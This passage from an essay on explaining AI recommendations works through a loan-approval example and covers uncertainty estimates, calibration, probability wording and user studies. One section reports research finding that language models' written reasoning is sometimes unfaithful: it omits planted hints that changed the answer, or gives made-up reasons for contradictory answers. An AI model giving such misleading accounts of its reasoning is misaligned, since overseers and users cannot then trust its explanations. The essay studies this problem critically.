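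*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) gives a version of the formula that compares h with a specific rival instead of with "not h". This is useful in medicine, where a doctor often chooses between several diagnoses and the same symptom can count for one and against another.

### What doctors thought of the arguments

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, tested arguments for such a choice on eight physicians from two German hospitals. The physicians read ten reports on real patients who had briefly lost consciousness, because of an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure (one with a psychological cause). For each patient they gave their own diagnosis and explanation, and then rated three explanations that a program had produced:

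- An attribution argument gives two findings that support the diagnosis.
- A counterfactual argument describes which findings would have led to each of the other diagnoses.
- An exclusion argument gives two findings against each of the other diagnoses.

The physicians found the attribution arguments the easiest to understand and the most plausible. This may be partly because of how the program chose the findings. It took the two features that LIME ranked as most important, but replaced any that medical experts had not listed as relevant to the diagnosis with a less important one that they had listed. This makes an argument sound more sensible, but it would also hide a model's reliance on something irrelevant, such as April's postcode in the hiring example.

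Most of the physicians said they would not use any of the three types to explain a case to a colleague, although their own explanations often also excluded other diagnoses or listed symptoms. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the predictions. They also objected that every case came with the same types of argument, and expected explanations to vary with how complex or ambiguous the case was. The templates used "most likely" whether or not the model was nearly certain.

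Eight people are too few for firm conclusions about which type is best. In eight of the ten cases, all of these specialists chose the correct diagnosis before they saw any explanation, so the study could not show whether the arguments help doctors avoid mistakes.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write fluent reasons for almost any recommendation, but nothing in the process guarantees that it based the recommendation on those reasons. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They cannot easily read the computation inside the model, so they look for signs in its behaviour that the written reasoning did not produce the answer.

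One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning is to tamper with that reasoning. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers have cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after researchers corrupt a crucial step, the answer probably did not depend on that step.

Another approach is to plant a hint. Suppose a note in B's file says that a senior officer would refuse the loan. If the note changes the recommendation to "decline" but the model's reasons mention only B's debt, they leave out the cause of the change. *Lie to Me* describes an experiment with hints like this, which appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people. Three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without this training.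 All three are now well over a year old, and the experiment tested only this kind of hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models without planted hints, since people rarely plant them in everyday use. One warning sign is a model that gives the same answer to contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether A is a safer borrower than B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is safer than A. Each answer could come with sensible reasons about jobs and debts, but a consistent comparison of the two applicants could not have produced both. The reasoning models did better than the others but were "still not entirely faithful". A model that answers consistently can also pass this test with made-up reasons.

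Designers can avoid much of this risk by using a language model only for the conversation. In Berman's music game, GPT-4 interprets the player's questions, but the reasons come from the logistic regression model and the program puts them into fixed templates. The result is less fluent than GPT-4's prose, but GPT-4 can't add a reason that the weights don't support.

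## How can confidence be attached to a single feature?

A reason can come straight from a model's weights and still be doubtful. Applicant B's debt counts against approval because the application puts it at $52,000, but that figure may be out of date, or it may be right while the lender has too few past loans to know how much such a debt matters. Confidence in the reason "B has high debt" could refer to the accuracy of the figure or to how well the model has learned the effect of debt. It could also refer to how far the debt changes the model's overall confidence score, which involves no doubt about the debt. An officer can check the figure by asking B for a recent statement, but no document from B will show how well the model has learned the effect of debt.

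### Doubt about the value

Take an applicant C, who is like A except that the record of C's debt is old. The system gives a 60% probability that C still owes $10,000, like A, and a 40% probability that C now owes $52,000, like B. With the low debt, C's probability of repayment is 96%. With the high debt, the contribution changes from +1.0 to −1.1, the sum falls to 1.1 and the probability to 75%. The overall probability is the weighted average:

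0.6 × 96% + 0.4 × 75% = about 88%

A simpler program might put C's expected debt of $26,800 into the model, which gives 91%. This is too high because the logistic curve is flatter at the top, so a high debt would lower C's percentage more than a low debt would raise it.

The 88% alone doesn't show the officer that anything is in doubt. Another applicant could score 88% on facts that the lender has fully verified. For C, a bank statement would move the score to 96% or 75%, so if the lender approves only applicants above 80%, C's approval depends on what the statement shows.

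How the 60% is estimated depends on the feature. For an old debt record, the lender could count how often debts recorded that long ago have since grown. For a sensor, engineers can measure the typical error. A system that diagnoses skin lesions may first have to detect each visible property in a photograph, and the detector can output a probability for each one. These probabilities need to be calibrated as much as the final score does.

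*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) compares ways of explaining a prediction when some inputs are uncertain. Its model uses five chemical measurements to predict the quality of red wine on a scale from 0 to 100. When a measurement has a known margin of error, the program draws many possible values at random and calculates the measurement's contribution to the prediction for each one. The spread of these contributions is the contribution's margin of error. In the loan model, a debt of $10,000, give or take $8,000, would contribute +1.0, give or take 0.4.

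One version of the explanation shows these margins next to the bars. Another suppresses the uncertain features by making their bars shorter. It adds a penalty when LIME fits its linear model:

penalty = λ × the sum of (uncertainty of each feature × its weight)²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages large weights on uncertain measurements. The procedure therefore shifts weight to measurements that are certain. For one wine, alcohol's contribution fell from +2.5 to +1.3 and vinegar taint's shrank from −1.2 to −0.5, while sulphur dioxide's rose from +0.9 to +1.4.

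The wine model still relies on alcohol as much as before, so the suppressed explanation does worse on the fidelity condition that Peleška and Krutský call for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may mislead people about how much a feature matters, and they recommend showing it alongside the original explanation. They also retrained the model with a similar penalty so that it depends less on uncertain measurements. This avoids the mismatch between explanation and model, but it requires access to the training process.

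In interviews with 12 people from a university, most understood that an uncertain measurement makes its contribution uncertain, but they used this information differently. One man raised his estimate of the total uncertainty, although the margins only broke down a total he had already seen. A woman thought that a low vinegar taint should count in a wine's favour, whereas the model gave it a contribution of −0.1 with a margin of 1.0. She used the margin to justify adding a point to the wine's score. Margins of error can make people more careful, but they can also let people keep their initial opinion.

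In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues analysed the answers of 131 online workers who accepted or rejected wines. Each worker used two of five versions of the system, judging 15 wines with each version. Compared with plain bars, bars with margins of error took longer to use (18.3 seconds per wine instead of 15.3) and did not improve decisions or trust. Suppressed bars raised the average number of correct decisions from 12.6 to 13.9 and the average trust rating from 1.35 to 1.92, on a scale where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree".

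However, the researchers had chosen only wines that the system correctly accepted or rejected. Anyone who copied the system would have scored 15 out of 15, so the workers may have judged the wines better or may just have copied more. Wang and colleagues expect that suppressed explanations would also make people trust wrong predictions.

### Doubt about the contribution

Suppose B has now sent a bank statement confirming that the debt is $52,000. The contribution of −1.1 is also exact, in the sense that anyone can read the weight and do the multiplication. But the weight itself is still uncertain, because the model learned it from a limited number of loans, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different weight.

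Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary (2024), in *Ensured*, point out that a model can output a probability of 85% and still be highly uncertain that 85% is the right number. They build on a method called Calibrated Explanations, which gives a range for the probability and for the weight of each feature. For yes-or-no outcomes, the range for the probability comes from a procedure called Venn-Abers calibration:

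1. The developers set aside some past applicants whom the model did not train on, and record each one's score and whether they repaid.
2. They add B to this group as if B had defaulted. They then fit a curve of repayment against score that may rise or stay level but never fall. The curve looks like a staircase, and the height of each step is the share of applicants on it who repaid. The height of B's step is the lower end of the range.
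3. They repeat this as if B had repaid, which gives the upper end.

Suppose B's step holds 18 past applicants, of whom 10 repaid, and adding B doesn't move the edges of the step. If B counts as a defaulter, the share is 10 out of 19, or 52.6%. If B counts as having repaid, it is 11 out of 19, or 57.9%. A standard formula combines the two into a single probability:

p = upper / (1 − lower + upper) = 0.579 / (1 − 0.526 + 0.579) = 55%

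If the step instead held 98 past applicants, of whom 54 repaid, the formula would again give 55%, but the range would run only from 54.5% to 55.6%. The width of the range therefore shows how much evidence supports the 55%. *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers* (2023), which applies the procedure to machine maintenance, also treats a wide range as a sign that the probability is uncertain. B will either repay or default, so one end of the range was calculated using the correct outcome. Löfström and colleagues call that end perfectly calibrated, but nobody knows in advance which end it is.

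Calibrated Explanations then lists the features. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024) describes each entry as a condition that the case meets, such as "debt above $50,000", and a weight with its own range. A simple way to get such a range is to change the feature and calibrate again. With an average debt, B's probability of repayment would be 79%. If the Venn-Abers range around this figure ran from 73% to 83%, B's actual debt would lower the probability by 18 to 28 points. The officer can accept the debt as a reason against approval because it lowers the probability across the whole range, even though the size of the effect is uncertain.

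B's clean payment record is a harder case. With an average record, the probability would be 48%, so the clean record appears to add 7 points. If the range around the 48% ran from 40% to 58%, the true effect could be anything from +15 to −3. This range crosses zero, which means that the data don't establish whether the clean record raises or lowers B's chances. "Approve, because B has no missed payments" would then claim a direction that the lender cannot support. (Both examples treat B's 55% as exact. Its own uncertainty would make the ranges wider.)

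A range from −1 to +1 also crosses zero, but it shows that the payment record makes hardly any difference, so the explanation can leave it out. With a range from −3 to +15, the effect might be large, so calling it unclear would be more honest than leaving it out.

Löfström and colleagues also propose "ensured" explanations, which describe a change to a feature that would narrow the range around the overall probability. Suppose B owed $35,000 instead of $52,000. The probability of repayment would be 74%, and the range might be 1 point wide instead of 5 if the lender had many past applicants with such scores. From an ensured explanation, the officer would learn that the model's probability would be less uncertain if B owed $35,000. Many changes could narrow the range, so Löfström and colleagues rank the changes by a measure that weighs the remaining uncertainty against the new probability.

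Such an explanation is easy to misread. Paying off $17,000 would make B the kind of applicant the lender knows well, but the lender would learn nothing new about B as an applicant who owes $52,000. To become more certain about B at that level of debt, the lender needs records of more applicants with similar scores. Ensured explanations may be more useful to developers, who can use them to find where data are sparse, than to an officer reviewing B's application.

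### A feature's effect on the confidence score

An officer may also want to know what the model's confidence depends on. Thao Le and colleagues developed explanations for this, which they presented in two papers on the same pair of experiments. They define confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the two outcomes:

U = |2p − 1|

On this scale A's 96% becomes 92% and B's 55% becomes 10%. The user asks why the confidence is not below (or above) some threshold T, and the program looks for an altered case x′ that makes the following total as small as possible:

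distance between x and x′ + |U(x′) − T|

The distance is the sum of the changes to all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies. Without this division, a change of $1,000 in debt would count a thousand times as much as one extra year of education. The second term keeps the new confidence close to the threshold. The new confidence must also be on the other side of the threshold, and the recommendation must stay the same. If the officer asks why A's confidence is not below 80%, the answer could be that it would fall below 80% if A owed $31,000 instead of $10,000, though the model would still recommend approval.

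*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 63-year-old service worker who works 12 hours a week. The model predicts an income below $50,000 with 57.8% confidence. If the person were a manager, the prediction would be the same, but the confidence would be only 30.1%. The occupation has a large effect on the confidence even though there is no doubt about what it is. Describing the model as "unsure because of the occupation" would invite the reader to check the occupation unnecessarily.

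The researchers presented these explanations as tables of altered cases or as graphs of how confidence changes with one feature. They tested both on 180 online workers, half of whom saw predictions about income and half about whether employees would leave a company. In each half, 30 people saw tables, 30 saw graphs and 30 saw no explanations. Each of the ten questions described three people and asked which person's prediction the model would be most confident in. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and "I don't have enough information to decide" scored zero. Afterwards, the workers rated their trust in the model.

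Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, report these effects compared with no explanation, where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means that everyone with explanations did better than everyone without:

| | Understanding, tables | Understanding, graphs | Trust, tables | Trust, graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
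| Income | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Employees leaving | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

All eight effects are statistically significant. The 2023 paper describes all of them as larger than 0.41, which doesn't match the two trust figures for tables. Graphs did not produce significantly better understanding than tables in either experiment, and they produced more trust than tables only for income.

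The effects on understanding are less impressive than they look, because the workers without explanations had no information about the model's confidence and could only guess or decline to answer. The experiments still show that most people can read such explanations. The trust ratings do not measure reliance, since nobody had to decide whether to follow a prediction. Le and colleagues leave the effect on decisions to future work.

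The workers' comments also show that some misread the explanations. In the experiment about employees, the explanations gave categories such as job level as numbers, and many people assumed that confidence rose or fell steadily with the number. This accounted for 39 of the 41 wrong answers about categories in the group with tables, and 21 of the 27 in the group with graphs. Other workers looked for the nearest example instead of the trend. One had to choose between daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247, and picked 247 because it was closest to an example with a rate of 400. The model was more confident at lower rates, so the right answer was 200. An officer who saw one altered version of A's application could make the same mistake with the next applicant.

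### Uncertainty that more data can remove

Researchers distinguish epistemic (reducible) uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty, which comes from chance. *ConformaDecompose* (Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with sales forecasts. Forecasts for an established product are uncertain mainly because demand fluctuates. Forecasts for a new product can be much more uncertain, even if demand fluctuates no more, because there is little experience to learn from.

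In the loan example, one document would remove the doubt about C's debt. Data on more past loans would narrow the range around B's 55%. But even if data on a million loans narrowed it to almost nothing, about 45 in 100 applicants like B would still default, and the lender couldn't tell from their applications which ones. A new feature, such as the finances of B's employer, might help identify some of them. Uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given model and set of features, as Yapicioglu and colleagues also note.

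A low confidence score and a wide range call for different responses. If B's 55% has a narrow range, the model has learned all it can from these features, and collecting data on more loans of the same kind won't help. A score of 96% with a wide range might be too high, and more data would help.

Some reducible uncertainty comes from the cases that developers use for calibration. Yapicioglu and colleagues study this for models that predict a number, such as the price of a used car. Conformal prediction is a common way to put an interval around such a prediction. In its simplest form, developers measure the model's errors on a set of held-out cars, find the size that 90% of them stay within, and add that margin on both sides of every new prediction. If the new cars come from the same mix as the held-out ones, at least 90% of the intervals will contain the true price on average. But the margin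 depends on all the held-out cars, so large errors on old, damaged cars can widen the interval for a nearly new one.

ConformaDecompose measures this effect for one prediction at a time. It sorts the held-out cases into groups by their features, the model's predictions and how unstable those predictions are. Starting with the group least like the new case, it reduces the group's weight almost to zero and recalculates the interval. It keeps the change if the interval gets no wider, and then moves on to the next group. The reducible share is the total shrinkage divided by the original width.

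In one example, the car was seven years old and on sale for about $40,300. Its interval narrowed by 6.4%, from $4,855 to $4,545. The cars in the group that had widened it most were almost 20 years old on average and cost about $8,000. A dealer could learn from this that the interval is wide partly because of cars that have little to do with this one, which a list of the car's own features would not show.

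The reducible share is a rough figure, however. The 6.4% came from sorting the held-out cars into four groups, but the share was 23% with six groups and 19% with eight. The method also keeps only changes that don't widen the interval, so the share can never be negative and may include some shrinkage due to chance. Narrower intervals can also miss the true value more often. On data about the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, the average width fell from 6.7 to 5.7, but the proportion of intervals containing the true value fell from 91% to 85%, below the 90% target. Yapicioglu and colleagues claim no guarantee for the narrower intervals and recommend them only for diagnosis.

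### When the ranges mislead

Venn-Abers calibration and conformal prediction both assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If a recession makes the loan model poorly calibrated, the range around B's probability could stay just as narrow, because its width depends on the number of past applicants and not on when they applied.

An unusual applicant can cause the same problem in normal times, because Venn-Abers calibration uses only the model's score, not the features behind it. An applicant with a far larger debt than anyone in the data, and a job exceptional enough to offset it, could get the same sum of 0.2 as B. The range would be as narrow as B's, although the lender has never dealt with anyone like this. Separately checking whether each feature lies within the values seen in the training data would catch this applicant, but it could miss someone whose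 features are ordinary individually and new only in combination.

Correlated features cause a different problem, because the effect of each one may be uncertain even when their combined effect is clear. Suppose the lender adds credit-card debt to the model, and it rises and falls with total debt. The data may show that the two together contribute −1.1, give or take 0.2, but not how to divide this between them. The model might give −0.6 to total debt and −0.5 to card debt, each with a margin of 0.8. Both ranges include zero, so an explanation that treated them separately would give no firm reason against approval, even though the two together are a very firm reason. The designer can avoid this by treating the two features as a single reason.

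A related weakness of explanations that change one feature at a time is that they can describe applicants who cannot exist. For example, a graph in the style of Le and colleagues could show the model's confidence for a card debt of $40,000 while holding total debt at $10,000.

The calculation for C also changes only one feature, assuming that if C's debt has grown to $52,000, everything else about C is still as good as A's. But someone whose debt has grown that much may well have a weaker credit history too. If C's debt had grown and C's credit history were as weak as B's, C would match B in every feature and have a 55% chance of repaying instead of 75%. C's overall probability of repaying would then be 80% instead of 88%, even though the system's confidence in the debt figure hasn't changed.

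## How should an explanation differ between clear-cut and uncertain cases?

C's file looks almost as good as A's, apart from one old record. B's file is complete, but some facts in it make repayment more likely and others make it less likely. An explanation that works for all three applicants has to show how probable repayment is, how far the reasons conflict and whether any reason is in doubt. These can vary independently, so the explanation needs to state each one separately.

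### A procedure for the three applicants

The following procedure does this for the loan model, which recommends approval above 50%. This cutoff and the others are invented, so a real lender would have to choose its own.

1. Compute the probability of repayment. If a feature's value is in doubt, average over the possible values.
2. Sort the contributions into reasons for and against approval, largest first. Call a reason strong if its contribution is at least 1.0 in either direction, which multiplies or divides the odds of repayment by 2.7 or more.
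3. Mark a reason as doubtful if the value may be wrong, or if the data don't establish whether the feature raises or lowers the probability.
4. Choose a qualifier. Use "almost certainly" from 90%, "probably" from 60% and "slightly more likely than not" from 50%, with the same bands in reverse for default.
5. Choose a layout. Within 10 points of the approval cutoff, show both sides and make no recommendation. Otherwise make a recommendation and give the reasons for it, adding the opposing reasons if they total 0.3 or more. Always keep a doubtful reason, and give the probability for each value it might have.

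Assume that the lender has verified every fact except C's debt and has enough past loans to know the direction of every contribution. The procedure then gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of repayment | 96% | 55% | 88% |
| Reasons for | Job, debt, credit history, payments | Job, payments | Job, debt, credit history, payments |
| Reasons against | None | Debt, credit history | None |
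| Doubtful reasons | None | None | Debt |
| Qualifier | Almost certainly | Slightly more likely than not | Probably |
| Layout | One side | Both sides, no recommendation | One side, debt marked |

The explanation for A is short:

> The model recommends approving Applicant A, who will almost certainly repay (96%). A has a much steadier job, much less debt and a better credit history than the average applicant, and has missed no payments.

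B's has two lists:

> The model makes no recommendation for Applicant B, who is slightly more likely than not to repay (55%). A much steadier job than average strongly supports approval, and having no missed payments weakly supports it. A debt of $52,000, compared with an average of $30,000, counts strongly against approval, and a below-average credit history counts weakly against it.

C's resembles A's until it comes to the debt:

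> The recommendation is to approve Applicant C, who will probably repay (88%). C has a much steadier job than average, a better credit history and no missed payments. C's debt was also low ($10,000), but the record is old and there is a 40% chance that C now owes $52,000. The probability of repayment is 96% if C owes $10,000 and 75% if C owes $52,000.

### Conflicting reasons and missing facts

B and C have different scores, but they could easily have had the same one. An applicant D, exactly like B except for a far better job that contributes +3.0 instead of +1.2, would have a sum of 2.0 and an 88% probability of repayment, the same probability as C. An officer who saw only "Approve. Confidence: 88%" could not tell that D has a large, verified debt and that C may have no large debt.

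The two cases call for different actions. A new bank statement could change C's probability but not D's. Whether C's statement is worth requesting depends on the lender. Under the 50% rule, C gets the loan either way, so checking would be a waste of time. But suppose that a repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default costs $4,000. The lender then breaks even at a probability of 80%, and should approve C at 88% but not at 75%. If C's debt has grown, approving the loan loses an average of $250:

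0.75 × $1,000 − 0.25 × $4,000 = −$250

There is a 40% chance of this, so a check that would prevent it is worth $100. The officer should request the statement if doing so costs less.

With B, the officer has to weigh the reasons. The model has already weighed the same four facts, and if she just weighs them again, she may only add her own mistakes. She can improve on the model if she has information that the model lacks. For example, the model has only a total for B's debt. If most of the $52,000 paid for a nursing degree that B has just finished, the officer might decide that the debt counts for less than usual.

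People may not respond differently to different kinds of uncertainty unless someone tells them to. In *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025), participants estimated house prices, saw a price range from an AI system and could then revise their estimates. In one experiment, 40 participants learned about uncertainty from variation in prices, and another 40 learned about uncertainty from gaps in the system's knowledge. Both groups relied less on the system when the range was wider, with no significant difference between them.

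In another experiment, some participants saw a separate rating for each source of uncertainty. On average, they moved their estimates 88% of the way to the middle of the system's range when both ratings were "very low", and 18% of the way when both were "very high". Again, it made no significant difference which source was responsible. However, these participants had no document to request and could respond to doubt only by relying less on the system, so it was reasonable to treat both sources alike. Neither source was a missing fact about the particular house, which would have been closer to C's case.

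An explanation can suggest what the user should do. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for designers, recommends stating the right action for each level of confidence and being specific about missing data. Its example is a running app that warns people in the evening that its routes don't account for street lighting, instead of just telling them to be careful. For a lender with an 80% cutoff, C's explanation should likewise begin with "Check C's debt before deciding".

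Professionals can misjudge uncertainty when they have to interpret it themselves. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of staffing needs on 16 hospital staff, most of whom planned shifts as part of their job. A shaded band around each forecast showed the uncertainty, and an information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. Participants scored at least 0.94 out of 1 at finding the days that needed action, which the interface highlighted, but between 0.28 and 0.50 at finding the days with the most or least uncertain forecasts. Adding the bands also lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7.

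Marking a specific doubt creates a different risk, since people may treat the mark as a substitute for checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made decisions with the help of a language model. They clicked on fewer links and searched the web less when the display marked how uncertain the relations within an answer were. An officer might similarly read that C's debt is doubtful, feel that the system has dealt with the problem, and approve the loan without a statement.

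### Cutoffs and dropped reasons

If B owed $48,000 instead of $52,000, the probability of repayment would be 59.9%, and the officer would still see two lists and no recommendation. If B owed $47,800, it would be 60.1%, and the explanation would begin "Approve. Applicant B will probably repay". Both probabilities round to 60%, so the officer would see the same number in both cases but a recommendation in only one. The $200 difference in debt changes the probability by only 0.2 points, while the uncertainty about B's score could easily be several points.

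Any procedure that chooses between a few fixed phrases will have such cutoffs. A designer can make them matter less by printing the number next to the phrase and keeping neighbouring layouts similar. With a debt of $47,800, B would still get the reasons on both sides, and only the opening would change.

The cutoffs should also fit the decision. For a lender that approves only above 80%, the band without a recommendation would run from 70% to 90%. The procedure would then recommend declining B and would make no recommendation for C until someone had checked the debt. B's repayment is as uncertain as before, but the decision is easier because 55% is no longer close to the cutoff.

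Leaving out weak reasons can make a close case look clear. Suppose applicant E has the same steady job as B, slightly more debt than average, a slightly weak credit history and one missed payment. The job contributes +1.2 and the other three features contribute −0.4 each, so they cancel out and E has the same 55% as B. If the designer showed only contributions of 0.5 or more, the officer would see one good reason for approving E and none against. The procedure avoids this by adding up the opposing reasons before deciding whether to show them. If there are too many to list, the explanation can group them, for example as "three smaller points against, which together count as much as the job".

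### What people understand by "probably"

Suppose C's explanation said only that it was "possible" that the debt had grown to $52,000. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), studies have found that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The average is close to the actual 40%, but an individual officer's reading could be far from it. An officer who took the word to mean 17% would put C's probability of repaying at more than 92%, while one who took it to mean 89% would put it at 77%. If the lender's cutoff was 80%, the two officers would make opposite decisions.

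Other phrases at least have a recognisable order. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines earlier studies and gives average readings of 85% for "very likely", 72% for "quite likely" and 59% for "somewhat likely". However, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites an experiment in which people took the same phrases to mean higher probabilities when the event was more common. "Will probably repay" could therefore sound safer at a bank where nearly everyone repays than at a lender with many defaults. *Rel-A.I* (2024) found that how often people relied on an answer introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" also varied, by up to 20%, with contextual factors such as the subject and their earlier experience with the system.

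Using a language model to write the qualifiers adds another source of error. USC Information Sciences Institute's *When Probably Isn't Enough* reports that people take "likely" to mean about a 67% chance, whereas GPT-4, a model from 2023, often put it closer to 80%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared several language models with a benchmark from 20 studies of people and also found that the models gave the phrases higher probabilities than people did. If such a model described an 80% chance of repayment as "likely", the officer would take it to mean closer to 67%. A fixed table of phrases, as in step 4, at least gives the same score the same words every time.

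Printing the number next to the phrase helps more than defining the phrases in a separate key, which readers often ignore, as *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) points out. But people disagree about what the number measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who regularly used AI tools. Some thought a chatbot's percentage was the probability that its answer was correct. Others took it as the proportion of the answer that was correct, or that came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, and several changed their interpretation during the interview.

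An officer who thought 88% meant "already checked" would see no need to look into C's debt. "Of 100 applicants like C, about 88 repay" is harder to misread. It also makes it easier to see that about 12 don't repay, which may be too many for some lenders.

### When a wrong case looks clear-cut

The procedure assumes calibrated scores. With the model's original, overconfident scores, explanations for applicants like A would include "almost certainly", even though 14 in 100 of those applicants defaulted. Dividing every sum by 1.75, as before, changes A's qualifier to "probably", but also shrinks the contribution of A's job from 1.2 to 0.7, so the job no longer counts as a strong reason. The designer should therefore choose the cutoff for strong reasons after calibrating the model.

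Calibration does not add any reasons against approving A. All four contributions still favour repayment, so an applicant like A who will default still gets a one-sided explanation. Something that isn't in the model, such as an illness, may cause the default. When the reasons agree, the officer knows only that the model's features agree.

Confident mistakes can also damage trust. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people an answer from a chatbot, usually with some sign of its confidence or sources, and then revealed whether it was correct. Trust fell by 0.57 points on a five-point scale among people who had seen a sign of high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen a sign of low confidence, averaged over right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues suggest that erring on the side of low confidence may be better. For the lender, however, scores that are too low are also uncalibrated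 and could lead officers to turn down good applicants.

### Withholding the recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues for going further than the procedure does, with an approach called evaluative AI. The system need not recommend anything. Instead, the person chooses which options to consider, and the system provides evidence for and against each one. Miller compares this to a friend called Prudence, who asks what you propose to do and points out its strengths and weaknesses. He compares most current systems to another friend, Bluster, who always gives an opinion and defends it, even when unsure.

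Miller argues that people tend either to ignore recommendations or to follow them blindly, and that explanations have done little to change this. A recommendation draws attention to one option, and an explanation that only defends that option doesn't help people test it. Experts, by contrast, often start with a hunch and then look for evidence for and against it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

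Miller gives the example of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, each of which the doctor can then examine. The evidence for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, includes the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding. Its asymmetric shape and recent change of colour count against that diagnosis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind, which uses weight of evidence to measure the evidence in images of skin lesions.

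Evaluative AI would add less to the loan decision, which has only two options. Any evidence against approving B is also evidence for declining, so B's two lists already contain most of what such a tool would show. The tool would be more useful if the officer could also consider a smaller loan or a guarantor. For A, withholding the recommendation would make little difference, because an officer who sees four reasons for approval and none against can easily guess the recommendation.

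The main objection to evaluative AI is that it takes effort people may be unwilling to make. An officer with a long queue could glance at B's lists, notice the steady job and approve. Miller himself asks why people who ignore recommendations and explanations would consider evidence, and he doubts that his approach would reduce their mental workload. He hopes they will engage more if they can choose which options to explore. Experiments have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards the New XAI* that decisions became more accurate, but Kornowicz (2024) found no significant improvement in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. In Kornowicz's study, only 63% of the participants who had to click to see the evidence did so every time.

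Miller recommends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up infrequently and leave the person time to explore the options. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale, which would include most consumer loans. A lender could still withhold the recommendation in close cases like B's, where it is little better than chance, and recommend a decision in the rest, so that the officer has more time for the close ones.

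## How can one tell whether an explanation calibrated its users or persuaded them?

Researchers often judge an explanation by whether people's decisions become more accurate, as Le and colleagues did for evaluative AI. But persuasion alone can raise accuracy, so to distinguish it from calibration, researchers have to measure separately how often people follow correct recommendations and how often they follow incorrect ones.

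The distinction comes from research on recommender systems, which suggest products such as books and films. In *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), Bilgic and Mooney contrasted promotion, where an explanation convinces people to take an item, with satisfaction, where it helps them judge whether they will like it. They had people rate each recommended book twice, first after seeing only an explanation, without the title or author, and again after reading about the book itself. The two ratings should match if the explanation informs people, and the first should be higher if it only promotes the book.

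A chart of how readers with similar tastes had rated the book led people to overrate it. Two other explanations did not, on average: a list of words from the book's description that matched the person's tastes, and a list of the person's own past ratings that had most influenced the recommendation. Because large overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average, Bilgic and Mooney also checked whether the two ratings rose and fell together. Even the second rating was only an estimate, since nobody had time to read the books.

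### One hundred loans

Loans eventually have a known outcome, so researchers can count mistakes directly. Suppose they take 100 past loans and ask loan officers whether each borrower repaid, yes or no. A model recommends an answer each time, and 80 of its answers are right. Some officers see only the recommendations, while others also see either a persuasive or a calibrating explanation. The average officer in each group does the following:

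| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Calibrating explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 60 | 72 | 66 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Agreement rate | 70% | 88% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| d' | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.78 |

The agreement rate is the share of all recommendations that the officer follows. Because the questions are yes-or-no, she is right whenever she follows a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. Without explanations, she follows 60 right recommendations and rejects 10 wrong ones, so her accuracy is 60 + 10 = 70.

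The persuasive explanation raises accuracy by six points, but only by bringing officers closer to copying the model. An officer who accepted every recommendation would score 80%, the same as the model alone, and only the officers given the calibrating explanation do better. They agree with the model as often as officers without explanations do, so a researcher who measured only agreement would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

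Comparisons of accuracy also depend on how good the model is. If the model were right in 95 of 100 cases and the officers followed right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before, the accuracies would be 74%, 87% and 82%. The persuasive explanation would look best, although all three groups would do worse than the model. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) warns that when an AI is almost perfect, people who trust every answer are usually right, so all types of explanation appear to work. In that experiment, every participant judged the same four wrong answers, so easier mistakes could not explain differences between the groups.

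### Telling right recommendations from wrong ones

The last row of the table comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to people who receive AI recommendations. In this theory, each recommendation seems more or less convincing to the officer, and she follows it if it seems convincing enough to pass her threshold. Right recommendations seem more convincing on average, but some wrong ones seem more convincing than some right ones.

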